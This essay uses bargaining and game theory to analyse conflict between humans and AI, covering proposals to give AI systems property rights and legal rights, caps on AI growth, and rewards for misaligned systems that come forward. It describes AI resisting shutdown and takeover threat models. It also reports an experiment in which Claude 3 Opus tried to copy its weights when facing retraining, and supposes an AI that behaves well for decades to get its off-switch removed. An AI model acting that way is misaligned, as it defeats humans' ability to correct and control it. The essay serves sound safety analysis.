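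Institutions can penalize a state for breaking a promise, but the penalty often comes later than the gain. Suppose breaking a rule would bring the leading state 30 units of benefit at once but lose it 5 units a year as other countries cooperate less. The total loss would exceed the gain only after six years, so a government that looks further ahead than that will keep the rule, while a president who looks only four years ahead will break it.

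This kind of restraint can survive a huge military imbalance, such as the one between the United States and Luxembourg, as long as the stronger state wants something from the weaker ones. If it stops needing their bases, markets and votes, they have to rely on its values, or on its own courts and voters, to restrain it. Humans would be in a worse position with a dominant AI, because they might be unable to follow its reasoning as foreigners can follow an American election.

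### Moving slowly

The weaker side may not need a promise if power shifts slowly enough. In the model of small concessions that Fearon set out in a 1996 conference paper, each year's deal can be better for both sides than fighting that year, so neither has to trust the other about the next year.

Suppose B holds 50 of 100 districts, and each side's chance of winning a war equals its share of the districts. The winner keeps all 100 for good, and a war would cost B the equivalent of five. Fighting is then worth 45 districts to B. Now A demands one district a year. B values each year at 80% of the one before, so this year counts for a fifth of the total and all later years together for four-fifths. If B gives way, it holds 49 districts this year and can still fight next year for an expected 44. This is worth

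0.2 × 49 + 0.8 × 44 = 45.

B therefore gains nothing by fighting. If A demanded two districts at once, giving way would be worth only 44, and B would fight.

B faces the same choice every year. After 45 years, it has five districts left and fighting is worth nothing to it, so A can take the rest. Gradual change has kept the peace however unequal the two sides became, but it has not protected B's share.

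Slow change can still help the weaker side by giving it time to find allies or to learn what the stronger side wants. Between 1895 and 1903, Britain gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border, control of a future canal in Central America, and the boundary between Alaska and Canada. None of these was worth a war, and the two countries became close partners. Britain could concede safely because the United States wanted little else that Britain held. If the Americans had wanted all of Canada, Britain might have lost a great deal by being so patient.

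### Property and contracts for AI systems

Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein look for a promise that humans and AI could both believe. Their paper *AI rights for human safety* starts from current law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would do better with a replacement that shares 80%, so it has a reason to shut the AI down or retrain it. The AI then has a reason to resist, which gives humans a stronger reason to stop it.

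A 2024 draft of the paper gave numerical payoffs for this conflict. The first number in each cell is the humans' payoff and the second is the AI's.

| Before trade | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans keep the peace | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

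Threatening to punish an AI that attacks would not help much, because it already expects its owners to shut it down. Humans and AI could sign a treaty not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it. Salib and Goldstein point out that if either side broke the treaty, the other would not survive to sue.

Humans could also give AI systems a right not to be shut down. Salib and Goldstein object that humans can't convincingly promise to respect that right as AI grows more capable, and that the right benefits the AI only at human expense. The table shows why such a transfer fails. Each side could get 5,000 by attacking a peaceful opponent, so peace would have to give each side more than that. But peace produces only 6,000 in total, and a transfer doesn't increase the total.

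Trade can increase what each side would lose by attacking. If AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue, they might exchange a new cancer drug for computing power, and courts could enforce bargains of that size. Each side would gain a little from each exchange and lose all future exchanges by attacking. If trade would eventually bring each side another 3,000, an attacker would give up that 3,000.

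| With trade | AI attacks | AI keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans keep the peace | 0, 5,000 | 6,000, 6,000 |

Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful opponent. War is still possible, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. With these numbers, each side should keep the peace if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If trade were worth 10,000 to each, just over 11% would be enough. Very profitable trade could therefore support peace even between sides that hardly trust each other.

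An AI with property rights would also have something to lose besides its existence. Salib and Goldstein argue that courts could then use fines to deter it from fraud or violence, as they do with companies, and that these rights are therefore a foundation for legal duties.

### When the AI needs nothing

The argument assumes that humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think humans will for longer than many people expect, first because they may remain better at some valuable tasks, and later because of comparative advantage. But that doesn't stop an AI from taking what humans own, and an AI that gained nothing from human work would again be in the situation the first table describes.

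The danger could begin before trade ends. Suppose trade brings each side 500 a year and both know that the AI will stop needing humans in ten years. At the start, the remaining trade is worth 5,000 to the AI, which makes peace worth 8,000, compared with 5,000 for attacking. With three years left, the remaining trade is worth 1,500 and peace is worth 4,500, so the AI does better to attack. Humans who saw this coming would have a reason to act sooner. An uncertain end date would reduce the danger, because each side might still gain from many more years of trade.

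### Do rights speed up the transfer of power?

The strongest objection to the proposal is that the contracts that make peace profitable would also make AI systems more powerful, because they could spend their earnings on computing power, robots and lawyers. In the second table, peace is worth 6,000 to the AI and an attack on peaceful humans is worth 5,000. If several years of trade raised the value of attacking to 7,000, the AI would attack unless trade had also raised the value of peace above 7,000.

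Salib and Goldstein reply that where these rights make any difference, they should be expected to reduce the danger. This seems most plausible for an AI that would otherwise expect to be shut down soon and has a fair chance of winning a war. It is less plausible for an AI that humans could control safely for another ten years, because rights would let it build up strength it would otherwise lack.

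Governments could limit what AI systems may buy. The United States already restricts foreign ownership of its broadcasters, and a similar law could keep AI systems from owning weapons makers, power grids or chip factories. Such limits would preserve some human leverage. But an AI could get around them by working through human partners, and the richer it became, the more easily it could pay for lobbying against them.

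### Measuring AI and capping its growth

Goldstein suggests other remedies in his paper on war between AI and humanity. War games, better tests of military ability and research into how AI systems reach decisions would make the two sides less likely to disagree about who would win. He would also like AI systems to analyse evidence much as humans do, so that both sides draw the same conclusions from it.

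Good measurements don't remove the motive for preventive war, however, because humans might know exactly how fast they were losing ground.

That problem calls for a limit on growth itself. Goldstein proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities, partly by limiting how far AI systems can improve other AI systems. A cap would preserve human leverage directly, whatever the AI's values. If it limited only the speed of growth, sudden shifts would be less likely, but humans could still lose ground a little each year, as B did. A ceiling on capability would stop the shift, as long as every country and company observed it. But each of them would gain by secretly exceeding it, and the AI systems might gain too.

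Some of Goldstein's remedies would make it easier to keep a war limited. Humans might give AI systems their own territory, such as Antarctica, so that a dispute could be about its borders. Humans might also publish a "price list", an idea he takes from the physicist Leo Szilard. The list could match each human city with a cluster of computers that humans would destroy if AI systems destroyed the city. This threat would no longer deter an AI that could defend its computers or keep copies of itself elsewhere.

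Goldstein also suggests letting AIs take part in politics, either as citizens of existing democracies or through a democratic AI state. Political scientists have found that democracies almost never go to war with each other. But human voters have children who might die in a war, while copies of one AI might all vote the same way and lose very little by fighting. *AI rights for human safety*, which Goldstein co-wrote, treats political rights for AI as probably unnecessary.

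Goldstein's remedies can also conflict. A separate territory or state would help AI systems act together, but he also wants to make that harder by building systems that think in different ways and encouraging each to feel loyal to a human country. Governments would have to choose between one AI partner that could make binding agreements and many AI systems that could not easily unite against them.

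### Paying an AI to come forward

Humans can offer a deal to one AI without a new legal system. Some AI safety researchers want companies to reward misaligned systems that admit to their goals, report other systems' plans or do honest safety research. The reward might be money, computing power or a promise to keep the system's files and run it again later. For now, humans are the stronger side in such a deal, so the doubt is whether they will keep their promise.

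Suppose an AI has a 5% chance of taking over and values success at 100 and failure at 0, so an attempt is worth 5 to it. A promised payment worth 20 for not trying is better if the AI thinks humans are more than 25% likely to pay. If its chance of taking over rises to 30%, the same payment is too small even if it is certain. Small payments therefore work only with AI systems that are still weak or that would be satisfied with a small share of the world's resources. An AI with unlimited wants might demand a large share of all future resources, which no company could credibly offer.

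Deals could also make conspiracies between AI systems harder. If ten systems are planning a takeover and each has an independent 10% chance of accepting a deal to report the others, the chance that at least one accepts is 65%. If the ten are copies of one model, they will probably all decide the same way, and the chance stays close to 10%. Humans would also need to check an informer's claims, because an AI could collect a reward by accusing a harmless rival.

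Humans have an advantage in making such offers because they can point to courts and a history of honoured contracts, whereas AI systems plotting to break the law have less reason to trust each other's promises. This advantage is limited, because the plotters might arrange for each of them to hold some power after the takeover. A later government could also cancel a company's promises. Paying early, or putting the money in a trust with independent trustees, would reduce that risk.

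### A contract with a superintelligence

The philosopher Maria Sekatskaya argues in *Against Coercion* (2026) that humans can't control a superintelligence forever, because they would have to foresee every countermeasure of something faster and more intelligent than they are. She cites an experiment on Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic. In one setting where the model faced retraining, it tried in 35% to 80% of cases to copy its weights, the numbers that make up the model, to another location. Without information about the new training, it did so in 0.5% of cases. The experiment is evidence that a threat of retraining can make an AI resist, but it didn't test whether legal rights would make one cooperate.

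Her "synthetic social contract" would give AI systems at least two rights. It would be a crime to delete an AI system, and each system would own its weights and the computing power it needs to exist. In return, AI systems would pay taxes, answer for their actions in court and contribute to science and the economy. People would extend the rights gradually as each side showed it could be trusted.

Sekatskaya gives several reasons why a superintelligence would keep to the contract after getting what it wanted:

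- It might have come to share some human values and choose to keep them, as someone who loves babies would refuse a pill that ended that love.
- Other AI systems would join humans in stopping it, because a takeover would threaten them too.
- It would depend on human power stations, chip factories and institutions, and a war might destroy them.

The second and third reasons depend on leverage, and both could weaken. Sekatskaya accepts that robots might eventually do all the physical work. Other AI systems might defend one another's rights and let human rights lapse. Her argument against control is also a problem for the contract. If humans can't outwit a superintelligence for long enough to control it, they can't enforce a contract against it either, so they would depend on AI systems to enforce it.

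The right not to be deleted would take away the off-switch, one of the few forms of leverage humans would have over an AI with bad values. If people discovered such values only after granting the right, correcting the mistake might be a crime. Copies are a further problem because an AI that doubled its numbers every month would have 4,096 copies after a year, each perhaps with a claim to computing power. Sekatskaya leaves the treatment of copies to later debate and says that no contract can guarantee peace.

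Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, rely even more on the AI's values. They compare developers to parents who gradually give a child more independence, and hope that humans' creativity and ability to surprise will give a grown-up AI reasons to cooperate. But a superintelligence, unlike a grown child, might have no equals to restrain it. If it found humans dull, they would have nothing else to bargain with.

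### Giving up leverage last

Mohseni's model suggests that penalties can secure decent terms from an AI that doesn't care about humans only while they can still hurt it, and that once penalties stop working, humans must rely on how much the AI cares about them. The order in which humans make concessions therefore matters. If they let an AI own money, they can still take it back later, but if they give up an off-switch or the only factories that make advanced chips, they may be unable to recover them.

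The Irish Republican Army kept its weapons for seven years after the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. In that time Britain released IRA prisoners, Northern Ireland replaced its police force, and the two communities began to share power, though with long interruptions. The IRA finished disarming in 2005, in front of international inspectors. It could therefore watch the other side carry out most of the bargain before giving up its means of returning to war.

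Humans could likewise give AI systems limited property first and keep the power to shut them down until much later. This would work less well than it did in Northern Ireland, where the British government needed the peace to last after the IRA had disarmed, and voters and courts would have noticed if it broke its promises. A patient AI with bad values could keep every promise for decades, because good behaviour would be the quickest way to persuade humans to give up their last means of stopping it.
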